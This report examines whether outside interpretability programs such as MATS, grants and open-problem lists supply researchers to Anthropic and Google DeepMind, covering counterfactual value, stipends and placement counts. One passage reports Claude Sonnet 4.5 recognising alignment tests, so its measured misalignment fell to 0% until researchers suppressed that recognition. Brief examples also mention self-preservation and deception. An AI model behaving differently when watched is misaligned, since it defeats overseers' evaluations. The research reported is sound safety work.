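# Outside interpretability programs as a source of researchers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind

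## Outside interpretability research, lab teams and counterfactual value

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the companies building the most capable AI systems, both employ people to do it. Many others do it in universities, nonprofits, startups and short mentorship programs, and some of them later take jobs at those two labs. An outside project can therefore produce both a paper that anyone can read and a researcher whom a lab later hires. The question for this section is which matters more.

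What a sensible funder would pay for depends on whether the papers or the people matter most. A program valued mainly for its papers should take on the projects most likely to produce a useful result, and it hardly matters whether the researchers stay in the field. If the people matter most, a program could reasonably accept a minor result from a project that taught the researcher a great deal.

In practice the two usually come together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) listed the field's unsolved questions for anyone to take up. Both lead authors worked at Apollo Research, an independent AI safety organisation. By June 2026 one of them, Bilal Chughtai, was a primary contributor, with Joshua Engels and Callum McDougall, to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a paper that Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote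 with collaborators. Co-writing the list may have had nothing to do with his role in the later paper. But anyone crediting the outside work has to decide whether to count the list, the person, or some share of each.

### What interpretability researchers do

Developers train a language model by showing it an enormous amount of text and repeatedly making small adjustments to its numbers so that it predicts the text better. They don't write the rules it uses to answer questions. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, explained the basics in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. The billions of numbers set during training are called parameters, and the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a prompt are called activations. Anyone who has the model can print out both, but neither set is labeled.

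In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, contrasts his field with research on living brains. Neuroscientists can spend five years observing a handful of neurons, while computer scientists can look at billions of signals within minutes but then have to work out what they mean. Bau summarizes the job as finding out what information a network holds and what it uses that information for.

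A probe is a simple tool for detecting what information a network holds. For example, a researcher collects activations from harmful and harmless prompts, fits a basic statistical classifier that separates the two, and runs it on new prompts. Mechanistic interpretability goes further and tries to find the specific mechanisms by which the model gets from input to output. In the job listing *Research Manager, Interpretability*, Anthropic defines it as trying to discover how parameters map to meaningful algorithms, and compares it to reverse-engineering a binary computer program.

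In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for example, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to count to five and introspect deeply. The model counted to five while the researchers read its activations with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. To build it, they measured how a small change in the activations at a given layer shifts the model's chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, now or later, and averaged that effect over a thousand prompts. At any moment of processing, the lens gives a short list of words the model is disposed to say. During the count, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness".

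A list of words is weak evidence on its own, since the lens might be picking up by-products the model doesn't use. So the researchers also suppressed these representations. The model still wrote fluently and parsed its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that the lens misses concepts that take more than one vocabulary item to express, and that it returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

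### The two lab teams

Chris Olah, whose earlier work on image models drew Nanda into the field, leads interpretability research at Anthropic. The company last gave the team's headcount in *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024). In June 2024 the team had 18 members across San Francisco, Boston, New York, Seattle and London, and was "growing quickly". They had come from neuroscience, mathematics, biology, physics, data visualization and software engineering, so training in interpretability was never the only way to join. The team has presumably grown well past 18, since the Jacobian lens paper alone has sixteen authors, all at Anthropic.

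Google DeepMind has had at least two interpretability teams, Nanda's and one under Been Kim that does rather different work. According to Hindustan Times' *How Neel Nanda came to lead a Google DeepMind team at just 26*, Nanda joined in 2023 expecting to remain an individual researcher and took over a few months later, when the team's leader stepped down. The DiffusionGemma paper has fourteen authors, some from outside the interpretability team. That would fit a core group of perhaps ten, though an author list is weak evidence of a team's size.

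These numbers are small, so the question matters more in practice than it would for a department of five hundred. One hire in 2024 was more than a twentieth of Anthropic's team.

Both teams have changed what they work on. Anthropic describes its early research as mapping the internal mechanisms of models, and says it now increasingly applies those methods to real models to find out why they behave as they do. Google DeepMind's team has gone further. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split a model's internal activity into more readable components. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team looks back on that year, admits significant tactical errors, and says it has stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. It now starts from a safety problem and uses whatever tool helps.

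The Google DeepMind team's motivating example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that tracked this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. Because Anthropic published the result, Google DeepMind's researchers could learn from it without hiring anyone who had worked on it. They also argue that interpretability researchers' skills and research taste carry over to safety problems well beyond reverse-engineering. If so, these researchers can stay useful after the method they trained on falls out of use.

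### Who counts as outside

Outsiders can do much of this work because many capable models have public parameters. They can run experiments inside these models with just a computer, whereas experiments inside Claude need Anthropic's cooperation. According to the interview with 80,000 Hours, the field grew from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in about five years, far more than the two lab teams could hold.

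The open problems paper lists a fair cross-section of interpretability researchers. Besides Apollo Research, they come from EleutherAI, FAR AI, Decode Research and Leap Laboratories, from MIT, Harvard, King's College London and Imperial College London, and from MATS, an independent research fellowship in AI safety. The paper also includes staff of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a footnote marks work done before joining Anthropic, so outside and lab researchers are not strictly separate even within one paper. Neuronpedia, a website with tools for looking inside models, announced collaborations in January 2026 with both labs and with the National Deep Inference Fabric, the academic facility that Bau directs.

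Some outside research now comes from well-funded companies. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire claimed that single neurons are far more readable than most of the field believes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, while at OpenAI in 2023, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Nanda told reporters that understanding part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. It may take a year or more to judge the value of this result, as it does for most results from training programs.

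In this report, an outside program is a mentorship program, a grant or an open problems list that no lab runs. MATS qualifies, as does the open problems paper, because its lead authors worked at Apollo Research, although lab staff helped write it. Goodfire and Bau's laboratory do outside research, but neither is a program of this kind. The Anthropic Fellows Program is also excluded because Anthropic runs it and publishes fellows' work among its own team's notes. *Circuits Updates* (2026), for example, includes a fellows' project on a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

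Nanda's scholars are hard to classify because he leads a lab team but mentors them through MATS. The MATS profile *Neel Nanda* gives two counts, about 50 alumni in one place and about 60 scholars in another. Their research is directed by a lab employee who knows first-hand what a lab looks for in a colleague. Their work still counts as outside research here because they work for neither lab and MATS is independent of Google DeepMind.

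This choice makes the phrase "without the program" ambiguous when a lab employee does the mentoring. If MATS didn't exist, Nanda might still have found a few of the same people through his own blog posts and videos. If he didn't mentor either, his lab would get back the hours he spends on scholars. Removing only MATS fits the question better, because a funder of MATS pays for the program and has no control over Nanda.

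### What a placement adds

A program's counterfactual value is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A count of alumni in good jobs measures only what happened. When Hindustan Times profiled Nanda, seven of the more than fifty junior researchers he had mentored worked at major AI companies, but that figure doesn't show how many of the seven would have been there anyway.

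For a placement to add a researcher to a lab team, two conditions have to hold together:

- The person would not have arrived at the lab without the program.
- The lab would not have given the post to someone equally good.

If an alumnus would have joined the lab without the program, the program has not changed the team. The replacement is the next-best candidate, whom the lab would have hired if the alumnus had not applied. If the replacement would have been equally good, the program has changed who holds the job but not the work that gets done.

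Both conditions admit of degrees. Plenty of people would have reached a lab eventually, only later, and for them the program's contribution is acceleration: the time by which it brings forward a job, or a result, that would have come regardless. A replacement, likewise, may be nearly as good or much worse. A simple expression covers all of these cases. Let *a* be the value of the alumnus's work per year, *r* the value of the replacement's work per year, and *d* the number of years by which the program brought the alumnus's arrival forward. Then

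$$\text{gain to the lab} = d \times (a - r)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alumnus stays five years and does work worth 10 units a year (*a*). Without the program, the alumnus would have arrived one year later (*d*), and a replacement would have done work worth 8 units a year (*r*) in the meantime. The program's gain is 1 × (10 − 8), or 2 units, whereas a naive count would credit it with all 50. If the alumnus would never have come without the program, *d* would be the full five years and the gain would be 10 units. If the alumnus would have come a year later but the lab would have found nobody suitable for that year, *r* would be zero and the gain would also be 10 units. The gain is zero if *d* is zero or *a* equals *r*, however good the alumnus is.

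The formula is a considerable simplification. It assumes that an alumnus who arrived later would still have been hired, which is plausible if the team is growing but less so if hiring is frozen. It also covers only the lab. The person the lab would otherwise have hired may do good interpretability research at a university. Without the program, the alumnus might have stayed outside the lab and published, or might have gone into finance. A placement can therefore add someone to the field even if it adds nothing to the lab, or strengthen the lab at the field's expense.

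The value of helping a researcher start a year earlier depends on when one expects the decisive AI systems to arrive. If they arrive within three years, the extra year is a large share of all the work that person could do before then, whereas over forty years it is a modest gain.

The same test applies to papers. A result adds something only if nobody else would have published it at about the same time. If a rival group would have reached it six months later, the paper made it available six months sooner. A lab may also have already found the same result without publishing it, in which case the paper helps everyone except that lab.

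People who accept this accounting still disagree about the result. Some think a program's main benefit is the researchers it trains, while others think it is the published results. More hostile critics argue that moving researchers into the labs does harm, so placements should count against a program. Sceptics about placements argue that most alumni would have reached the labs anyway, or that the labs would have hired people just as good.

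## How mentorship, grants and problem lists prepare people for lab jobs

Someone who wants a job on an interpretability team usually has to show that they can already do the research, and most people can't when they first get interested. They have to learn the methods, produce work that a stranger can check, and meet researchers who might recommend them. They also need money to live on during the months this takes. A mentorship program tries to provide all of this. A grant mostly funds the time to do it, and a list of open problems is free but gives a beginner little more than a place to start.

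### Nanda's stream at MATS

MATS divides its fellowship into streams, each with one or more mentors who supervise fellows on a shared research agenda. When Nanda opened applications to his stream in August 2025, he asked applicants to research an interpretability problem of their choice for about 12 hours (20 at most) and send him a write-up. They could study for as long as they liked beforehand and take two more hours to write an executive summary.

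Nanda wanted applications that taught him something. In a good one, the applicant would pick a hypothesis about a model, gather evidence for and against it, and explain the result clearly. He encouraged applicants to use language models for both code and writing because he wanted to see how well they would do with the tools they would use in practice. By contrast, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, applicants may not write any part of the general MATS application with a language model unless a particular test or form allows it.

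About 32 applicants get into a five-week online phase. For the first three weeks they study part-time and try out projects together for a few days at a time. Then they pair up for a two-week, full-time research sprint. Nanda picks about eight people to continue, based largely on how the sprint went. Those eight spend twelve weeks in Berkeley, again in pairs, and each pair writes a paper. He meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, which adds up to 18 hours per pair, or 72 hours for four pairs. Scholars often stay on for another 3 to 12 months to finish the paper, and some write a second.

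Nanda says the typical scholar publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a leading machine learning conference, although in 2025 many of his scholars' papers were too recent to have finished peer review. The next round kept the five-week phase for about 32 people, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on a mailing list for discrete mathematics and algorithms researchers.

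Most of the 32 leave after five weeks, but some still benefit considerably. In one earlier cohort, five of those who left found other MATS mentors because they had taken part, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar who now works under Nanda at Google DeepMind, also mentors for MATS. He says in MATS's *Arthur Conmy* that he will interview sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take, so a good sprint can get someone noticed by two people at the same lab.

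Nanda reports that the median participant rates the online phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from a recruitment notice and the participants had just spent five weeks in the program.

Nanda's four most recent cohorts at that point included nine machine learning PhD students or recent graduates, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. In one cohort, five of the eight had done hardly any mechanistic interpretability before, so they presumably learned most of what they knew about it on the program. Conmy and Joshua Engels already had several strong papers when they joined, but Nanda reports that both say he still added a fair amount.

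### What a supervisor adds

Scholars do the daily coding and run the experiments themselves. Nanda mainly contributes what researchers call taste, the judgment to pick a good problem, abandon a dead end, and design an experiment that would settle the question. He thinks taste takes a long time to acquire because the feedback is poor. A researcher who picks a bad problem may not find out for months, and may never learn whether a different one would have gone better. But using taste takes very little time, so a short weekly meeting can change the course of a project.

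Suppose two scholars find a pattern in a model's activations that seems to show when the model is lying. They could easily spend a month refining their lie detector. An experienced supervisor might ask in the first meeting whether the lies in their data happen to be shorter than the true statements, in which case they may have built a detector of short sentences. Checking this would take perhaps an afternoon.

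A supervisor also knows which papers already exist and holds people accountable. Scholars have told Nanda that he is good at finding flaws in their ideas and keeping them motivated, but that he expects them to work independently and can be blunt.

Nanda describes his role as lending scholars his taste while helping them develop their own. Lending his taste improves the paper, but the scholar may not make better choices on the next one. A lab that later hires the scholar benefits only from the taste the scholar has developed. A paper written under supervision is poor evidence of how much they developed, because the supervisor helped to choose the problem and design the experiments.

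MATS also gives applicants to its empirical track one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a three-to-five-hour coding test. Mentors may then add their own interviews and tests. Fellows who show good judgment at the end of the program may well have had a fair amount of it when they applied.

### Stipends, computing and the extension

The Summer 2026 cohort was the largest MATS had run, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors across all its subjects. MATS offered each fellow $15,000 and a computing budget of $12,000 for the twelve weeks. For the Winter 2027 cohort, which starts in January and also runs for twelve weeks, MATS will pay each fellow $6,400 a month and cover housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical tracks can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, roughly four times the summer budget over the whole program. The MATS application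 page lists a lower computing budget for winter, $24,000 in total, which matches three months at the $8,000 monthly limit for non-technical tracks.

Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply get one. A fellow who takes the full year receives about $111,000 in stipends over 15 months. Mentors must endorse the applicants, and reviewers judge their work from the main program without knowing whose it is. MATS estimates that about 75% of fellows continue, and that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time people spend in the program. Most fellows therefore spend longer in the extension, which is a research job with less supervision, than in the twelve-week main program.

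Scholars often need this extra time to turn a project into a paper. MATS followed up with 36 scholars who had extensions between April and July 2024 and found that about three-quarters had published their research in some form. Several said they had only just begun to build momentum during the main program.

Jobs at the leading labs were much harder to get, even for scholars who had finished a paper. Many scholars wanted one, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and then did. One person did join such a lab, in a technical job outside safety. Of the 18 scholars who responded about five months after the extension, three were unemployed. Many had worried about labs asking for three to five years of engineering experience, which a few months of research can't provide. The sample is small, covers all of AI safety and dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence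 about Nanda's scholars today.

### Independent grants

The scholars in that 2024 group generally had to raise their own money for the extension, often from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants made over sixteen months, worth about $12.2 million in total, or roughly $37,000 each on average. One grant of $316,000 went to MATS in June 2022.

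The fund has no fixed salary scale. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, starts from industry pay and subtracts 30%, though he thinks self-employed people need 20 to 40% more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Hoagy Cunningham received $20,000 for six months, while the fund approved $220,000 for Alexander Turner to spend a year on interpretability and related alignment research. Habryka had doubts about the directions Turner kept choosing, but supported him because earlier grants had produced good work, some of it in areas where Habryka had expected nothing useful.

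Joseph Bloom's grant is unusually informative because the fund recorded what it expected to happen without it. Bloom received $50,000 in February 2023 to study decision transformers, models that choose actions instead of writing text. Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, expected that Bloom would otherwise look for money elsewhere and then try for an engineering job at a safety organisation, but thought Bloom would probably not get one because competition was so strong. Larsen still encouraged him to apply for these jobs because he believed people generally get more done inside an organisation than alone.

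Anthropic mentioned Bloom in its update that May. He also joined Nanda's stream at MATS and, by his own account, co-founded Decode Research, a nonprofit that builds research tools. MATS lists him as Head of Model Transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute. His grant looked like preparation for a junior engineering job, but he went on to a senior job outside both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He received a grant, took a training course and joined a mentorship program, so it's hard to say how much each one contributed.

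According to AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Arthur Conmy*, Conmy received $52,000 in July 2023 for six months of research with Nanda on why some components of a language model push against the correct answer when it has to supply a person's name. The grantmakers, who also ran the Long-Term Future Fund, liked Conmy's earlier research and Nanda's record as a mentor. They cited a good paper that Wes Gurnee had written under Nanda. Gurnee was later a lead author of Anthropic's Jacobian lens paper. By August 2025 Conmy was leading Google DeepMind's applied interpretability team. It would be odd to count his grant as a separate route from mentorship, since it paid for him to be mentored by Nanda, his future boss.

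Grants can help people stay in the field, but not everyone who receives one joins a lab team. In May 2022, Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin shared a $125,000 grant to investigate why neural networks develop separate modules. McDougall later worked on the DiffusionGemma paper, and Bushnaq went to Apollo Research. Jessica Rumbelow impressed the fund with her research at MATS and used a $195,000 grant to set up Leap Laboratories.

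The fund's best-known interpretability grants supported early work on sparse autoencoders. Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years, and Cunningham was first author of the resulting paper. Linchuan Zhang believes that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported on this subject, but doesn't name them (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). A senior figure in the field who read a draft objected that Anthropic's paper on the method was far more valuable, because only it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Even if that is right, the outside researchers had shown that they could do much the same work as the lab.

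By early 2024 the fund had raised its bar for interpretability grants, saying that other funders and employers were taking more interest in the field. Meanwhile, MATS has begun to pay for extensions itself, so an interpretability researcher who would have needed a grant in 2023 may now be paid by MATS for the same months of work.

Other funders have supported established researchers. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $70,000 for Nanda's independent interpretability research. The notice is undated, but the grant most likely came between his two lab jobs. He worked under Olah at Anthropic before leading the Google DeepMind team, according to Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda*. Nanda therefore didn't need a grant to get his first interpretability job, although that grant may have kept him in the field until his next one. He now makes small grants,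 such as $19,200 for a project by people in his MATS stream.

Grants can also pay for teaching. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* describes a two-year grant of $737,000 for Atticus Geiger's group to do research, write free course materials and run a mentorship program.

### Two lists of open problems

Nanda also wrote a guide for people who had no mentor or grant. *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* sorts possible projects into nine subjects, including very small language models, image models and how a model changes during training. He published it with a separate guide to getting started. He wanted to excite people and convince them that there was plenty to try.

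One of the subjects suits beginners particularly well. Nanda had trained a very small model to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. He trained it on a third of the possible sums. It memorised those and got the others wrong, but after much more training on the same sums it suddenly got the others right too. Nanda examined its parameters and found that it had learned to turn each number into a rotation around a circle. It added two numbers by combining their rotations, and totals past 113 wrapped around to the start.

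Nanda then deleted everything in the model that his explanation implied was irrelevant, and found that the model could even do better than before. He also found that the sudden improvement had been building gradually inside the model. He suggests that newcomers train a small model on a different task of this kind and try to work out its method. They can use the deletion test to catch their own mistakes.

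Some of Nanda's other suggestions need even less preparation. A newcomer can look at the text that most strongly activates a single neuron, guess what the neuron responds to, and write new examples to try to prove the guess wrong. A harder project is to explain how a one-layer model predicts "Prize" after "Nobel Peace". He says researchers are still very bad at understanding the layers involved.

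*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a review for readers who already know the field. Apollo Research assembled it on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, from the views of about 30 researchers at 18 organisations. Sharkey and colleagues published it in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025. It covers how to improve the field's methods, how to apply them to particular goals, and the social and technical problems that surround the work. A PhD student could find a thesis topic in it, and a funder could use it to decide what to support. Someone new to the field would do better to start with Nanda's list.

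Papers and hires are difficult to trace to either list. MATS can count its 631 alumni because they applied and enrolled, but anyone can take a problem from a web page and never mention it. Even a researcher who cites the list might have chosen the same problem without it. The researchers who wrote the 2025 review already had their jobs by then, so their careers don't show whether its list leads to hires. Four of them, Bloom, Bushnaq, Conmy and Rumbelow, had received grants years earlier.

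Nanda gives applicants to his program a long list of suggested problems. An applicant who does well on one can get into the sprint, then the full program, and later perhaps a lab. The problem list helps such an applicant towards a job, but only because a mentor reads the answers. Nanda says some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed the exercise so much that they decided to pursue research anyway, and these people would not appear in a list of MATS alumni.

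### What a lab can observe about a candidate

Anthropic (2024) reported hiring 10 people for its interpretability team in 2023. A team growing that fast has to judge many candidates quickly, and it knows far more about some of them than others.

A lab knows most about people its own staff have mentored. By the end of the twelve weeks, Nanda has read a scholar's application, judged their sprint and met them every week while they wrote a paper. He has also seen what they do when an experiment fails, which rarely appears in papers. He therefore knows a former scholar's work well before he hires them.

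Anthropic also has its own MATS stream. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, it begins with a session in which researchers pitch projects. Fellows have about a week to try some out before giving their preferences, and whoever pitched a project supervises it. Interpretability is one of many safety topics the stream covers. MATS says its fellows often join Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

MATS is still a less direct route to a lab job than an internship. Caleb Parikh, who wrote up the 2022 grant to MATS, noted that its fellows had fewer natural routes into a managed position than interns at an organisation would. A lab that runs an internship can offer the intern a job, but a fellow at an outside program has to apply, perhaps to a lab where nobody has worked with them. If the fellow's paper has two joint first authors and a well-known supervisor, that lab can't easily tell which of them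 had the good idea. It can ask the mentor, but if the mentor works for a competitor, both labs may want to hire the fellow.

Independent grantees have usually had less help, so their work is better evidence of what they can do alone. If someone with a six-month grant picks a sensible problem and publishes a convincing result, a lab learns that they can choose and finish a project without a manager. Software is also useful evidence. Bloom maintained TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library that Nanda had created, so researchers could judge his engineering from a tool they already used. A lab still can't see how a grantee would work in a team or respond when a colleague disagrees. The grant itself is a modest recommendation, since the fund accepted 37% of applications in the sixteen months to April 2023.

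Someone who has only worked from a public problem list has almost nothing but the write-up to show a lab. The lab may know the problem well, because researchers from both Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote the 2025 review of open problems, and they could quickly recognise a good answer to a question they had helped to pose. But the lab can't tell from a write-up how long the work took, how many attempts failed first or how much a language model contributed. If it liked the write-up, it would probably want to watch the candidate work on another problem.

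## The case that trained researchers are the main return

Two people who write an interpretability paper in a mentorship program may go on doing research for years, and they can use what they learned in every later project. People who see training as the main return think this later research is worth more than the paper, especially if the researchers do it inside a company that builds the most capable models.

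How long a researcher's career lasts depends partly on AI progress. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said around the start of 2026 that the median MATS fellow is 27, in a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview titled *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. In most professions, someone that age has more than thirty years of work ahead. But Kidd's central estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across the board, was 2033, and he put the chance of it arriving by 2028 at 20%.

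If human research stops mattering much once AGI arrives, training researchers looks much better to someone who expects AGI in the 2030s than to someone who expects it in two years. A fellow who started in June 2026 and took a full year's extension would finish around August 2027. That would leave about six years of work if AGI comes in 2033, but little more than a year at best if it comes in 2028, and job hunting could use up some of that time.

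### Skills that outlast a method

Interpretability methods can go out of fashion within a couple of years. Nanda's scholars wrote several papers on sparse autoencoders and the first paper on transcoders, which are similar small networks trained to imitate part of a model in a more readable form. They wrote it nine months before Anthropic's better-known work on transcoders. By August 2025 Nanda still considered sparse autoencoders useful, but he warned applicants that it was easy to waste effort on them when a simpler method would do. Someone who had learned only to train sparse autoencoders would be badly placed once the field moved on.

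The skills Nanda tries to teach are more general, and researchers can use them with whichever tools are current. He told 80,000 Hours that research has three stages, which he calls explore, understand and distil. Exploring means finding a hypothesis worth testing, and in interpretability it often takes more than half the project. Suppose a model seems to be trying to preserve itself. A researcher might read its written reasoning and suspect that it is confused about its instructions. To test this, they could reword the confusing part of the prompt and see whether the behaviour goes away. They would then have to explain the result to people who hadn't spent weeks on it.

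Some research skills may also become less valuable. MATS interviewed 31 senior people at AI safety organisations about whom they wanted to hire, and sorted the answers into three types of researcher. "Connectors" start new lines of research, "iterators" develop them through experiments, and "amplifiers" manage other researchers. Iterators were most in demand. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that he expected amplifiers to be in greater demand within a year or two, because AI tools were doing more of the technical work. If he's right, a scholar's coding practice will lose value faster than their judgment about experiments or their ability to supervise people.

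### What a researcher can do inside a lab

Researchers at Google DeepMind can work directly with Gemini, the company's own model, and a technique that Google adopts could affect hundreds of millions of users. But a good result isn't enough to get a technique adopted. According to Nanda, the people who decide what goes into a deployed model want to know whether the technique solves a problem they care about, whether it makes the model worse at anything else, how much it costs to run, and how hard it is to build in.

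An outside paper might show, for example, that a monitor catches most requests for help with cybercrime. A company with millions of ordinary users also needs to know how often the monitor flags harmless requests, which Nanda says papers often don't check. His team knows to check this, and it knows which evaluations the decision makers trust, some of which aren't public.

Building a technique into the product can be hard even when the technique is simple. Nanda gives the example of a version of Gemini in which researchers have found the concept of being ethical in the model's activations and turned it up. This would add very little arithmetic, but someone would have to insert it into highly optimised code that many other teams use, and those teams would worry about it breaking their own work. An employee can write the change and ask colleagues to approve it, whereas an outsider has to persuade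 a busy engineer to write it.

Nanda also argues that large companies miss many opportunities of this kind. Hardly anyone's job is to look across the whole company for easy safety improvements, so some changes that nobody would oppose happen very slowly, or never, unless a safety team pushes for them.

Few researchers influence senior decisions directly. Nanda says his manager, Rohin Shah, does because decision makers trust his technical advice. Nanda thinks safety staff keep that trust partly by saying when a fear is exaggerated. Most other researchers, including people on Nanda's own team, help people like Shah make their case, for example by showing that a technique works, making it cheaper or writing the code. A former scholar joining the team would probably start with this kind of work.

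Preparation also helps. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework commits it to having safeguards ready when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered an early warning for offensive cyber capabilities, and Nanda says this created a lot of interest in developing safeguards before they were needed. The standard quick fix for a safety problem is to train the model on more examples of the right behaviour. Nanda doesn't expect this to work for deception, so he wants researchers to have alternatives ready before anyone urgently needs one.

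Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is more doubtful about joining a lab to change its decisions. As Nanda's interviewer summarised her view, technical people spend most of their time on research and often lack the skills to build agreement among managers. Nanda sees some truth in this, but says researchers can leave much of the persuading to senior colleagues who are good at it. The value of a placement then depends heavily on how much influence those colleagues have. If a safety team's leaders have none, a new researcher there may achieve little beyond publishing papers.

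Placements can also make outside research more useful. Nanda advises outsiders to contact people who recently joined his team, because they are more likely to have time to reply and can pass promising work on to him. A former scholar who passes on good work could help get someone else's technique adopted, and that contribution would not appear in the scholar's own publications.

Nanda is describing his own employer, and he has good reason to think that work there matters. His account makes it plausible that a lab researcher has unusual influence, but it is too general to show how often former MATS scholars have changed what Google DeepMind does.

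### How many reached the labs

In August 2025, Nanda reported that he had mentored 50 junior researchers over the previous three years, with more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. Seven of the 50 (14%) were doing interpretability research at frontier labs, and two more (4%) led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute.

Fourteen percent may understate the share of finished scholars who worked at frontier labs. Nanda said in his 80,000 Hours interview that he had about 16 scholars at the time, because he isn't very good at getting them to move on. If all 16 were among the 50 and none had yet taken a lab job, the share among the other 34 would be about 21%. But the seven include people at any frontier lab, so some may have worked at neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind.

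The count is more than a year old. Wiblin, who conducted the interview on 21 July 2025, used the same figures of 50 and seven. Nanda planned to take about eight more scholars in January 2026 and, according to DMANET, another eight in June, for a total of roughly 66. No newer count of lab placements seems to be public. Dividing the old count of seven by 66 would give a misleading placement rate, since the June group finished the main program only in August 2026.

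These figures suggest how the researchers could eventually matter more than the papers. Nanda's scholars produced a little over four papers for every alumnus doing interpretability at a frontier lab. If each of those seven alumni led one paper a year, they would match the whole program's output in under five years, not counting any work by the other 43. The comparison is crude because it treats all papers as equal and credits the program with all of the seven's later work, including work they would have done anyway.

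The figure for the whole MATS program is much higher. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It gave a figure of about 80% when it was recruiting for Summer 2026 and had 446 alumni. Both figures include more than hires by lab interpretability teams, because MATS also trains people in policy, biosecurity and computer security, and its alumni work for nonprofits, universities, governments and startups as well as labs. MATS lists many of these employers but doesn't say how many alumni each has hired.

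The lab teams are also far too small to account for the 75%. If the 446 were roughly the pre-2026 alumni, 75% of them would be about 335 people. In July 2025 Nanda estimated that Anthropic's interpretability team had 25 or more members, and 80,000 Hours put his own team at about eight. Even if all 33 or so had come through MATS, they would be only about a tenth of the 335.

### Conmy, Engels and Panickssery

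Arthur Conmy is probably the best-known success from Nanda's stream. By 2025 he was running a team that develops interpretability tools for the models Google's customers use, which is very different from the project his 2023 grant funded. His career is a good example of research skill remaining useful after a change of topic. It is weaker evidence that MATS gave him that skill, because he already had several strong papers when he joined, and a lab might well have hired him for those.

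Joshua Engels was partway through a PhD in interpretability when Nanda, already convinced that he was excellent, persuaded him to leave a few years early and join Google DeepMind. A job offer produced this apparently large acceleration, and Nanda might have made the same offer after reading Engels's papers. The years Engels gave up wouldn't have been wasted either. Nanda thinks a PhD can be a better place than industry to develop a new research agenda, because students often have more freedom.

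Nina Panickssery's career may be better evidence that these programs train researchers. She joined MATS in summer 2023 under Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, and wrote a paper on steering Llama 2, Meta's openly available language model, by adding a vector to its activations. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing, and she joined Anthropic as a research scientist. She credits the program with helping her learn quickly, although in a testimonial on MATS's own website. MATS doesn't say that she joined Anthropic's interpretability team.

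Anthropic may have hired Panickssery partly because of that paper. If so, helping her publish made it easier for the program to place her, and a funder can't simply assume that she would have been hired without paying for the paper. Working on a weaker paper might have taught her just as much but helped her less in getting a job.

Some alumni go on to train others. Panickssery has mentored fellows at MATS and at SPAR, another mentorship program, and Conmy now takes MATS scholars. Kidd took part in the small MATS pilot and then stayed to expand the program. Nanda says he can have far more impact by helping 10 or 20 other researchers improve than by working alone. If his alumni do the same, MATS may deserve some credit for people it never admitted. But that credit shrinks quickly. If MATS deserves half the credit for a scholar's career, and the scholar deserves half the credit for a student's,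 MATS deserves only a quarter of the credit for the student's career.

### Kidd's case for acceleration

Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) audited 17 programs and found that none had published a comparison group. Kidd commented in response that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. He doesn't claim that MATS is the sole reason its alumni have jobs, but he said many would not have been hired without the program, and named Sara Price at Anthropic as an example.

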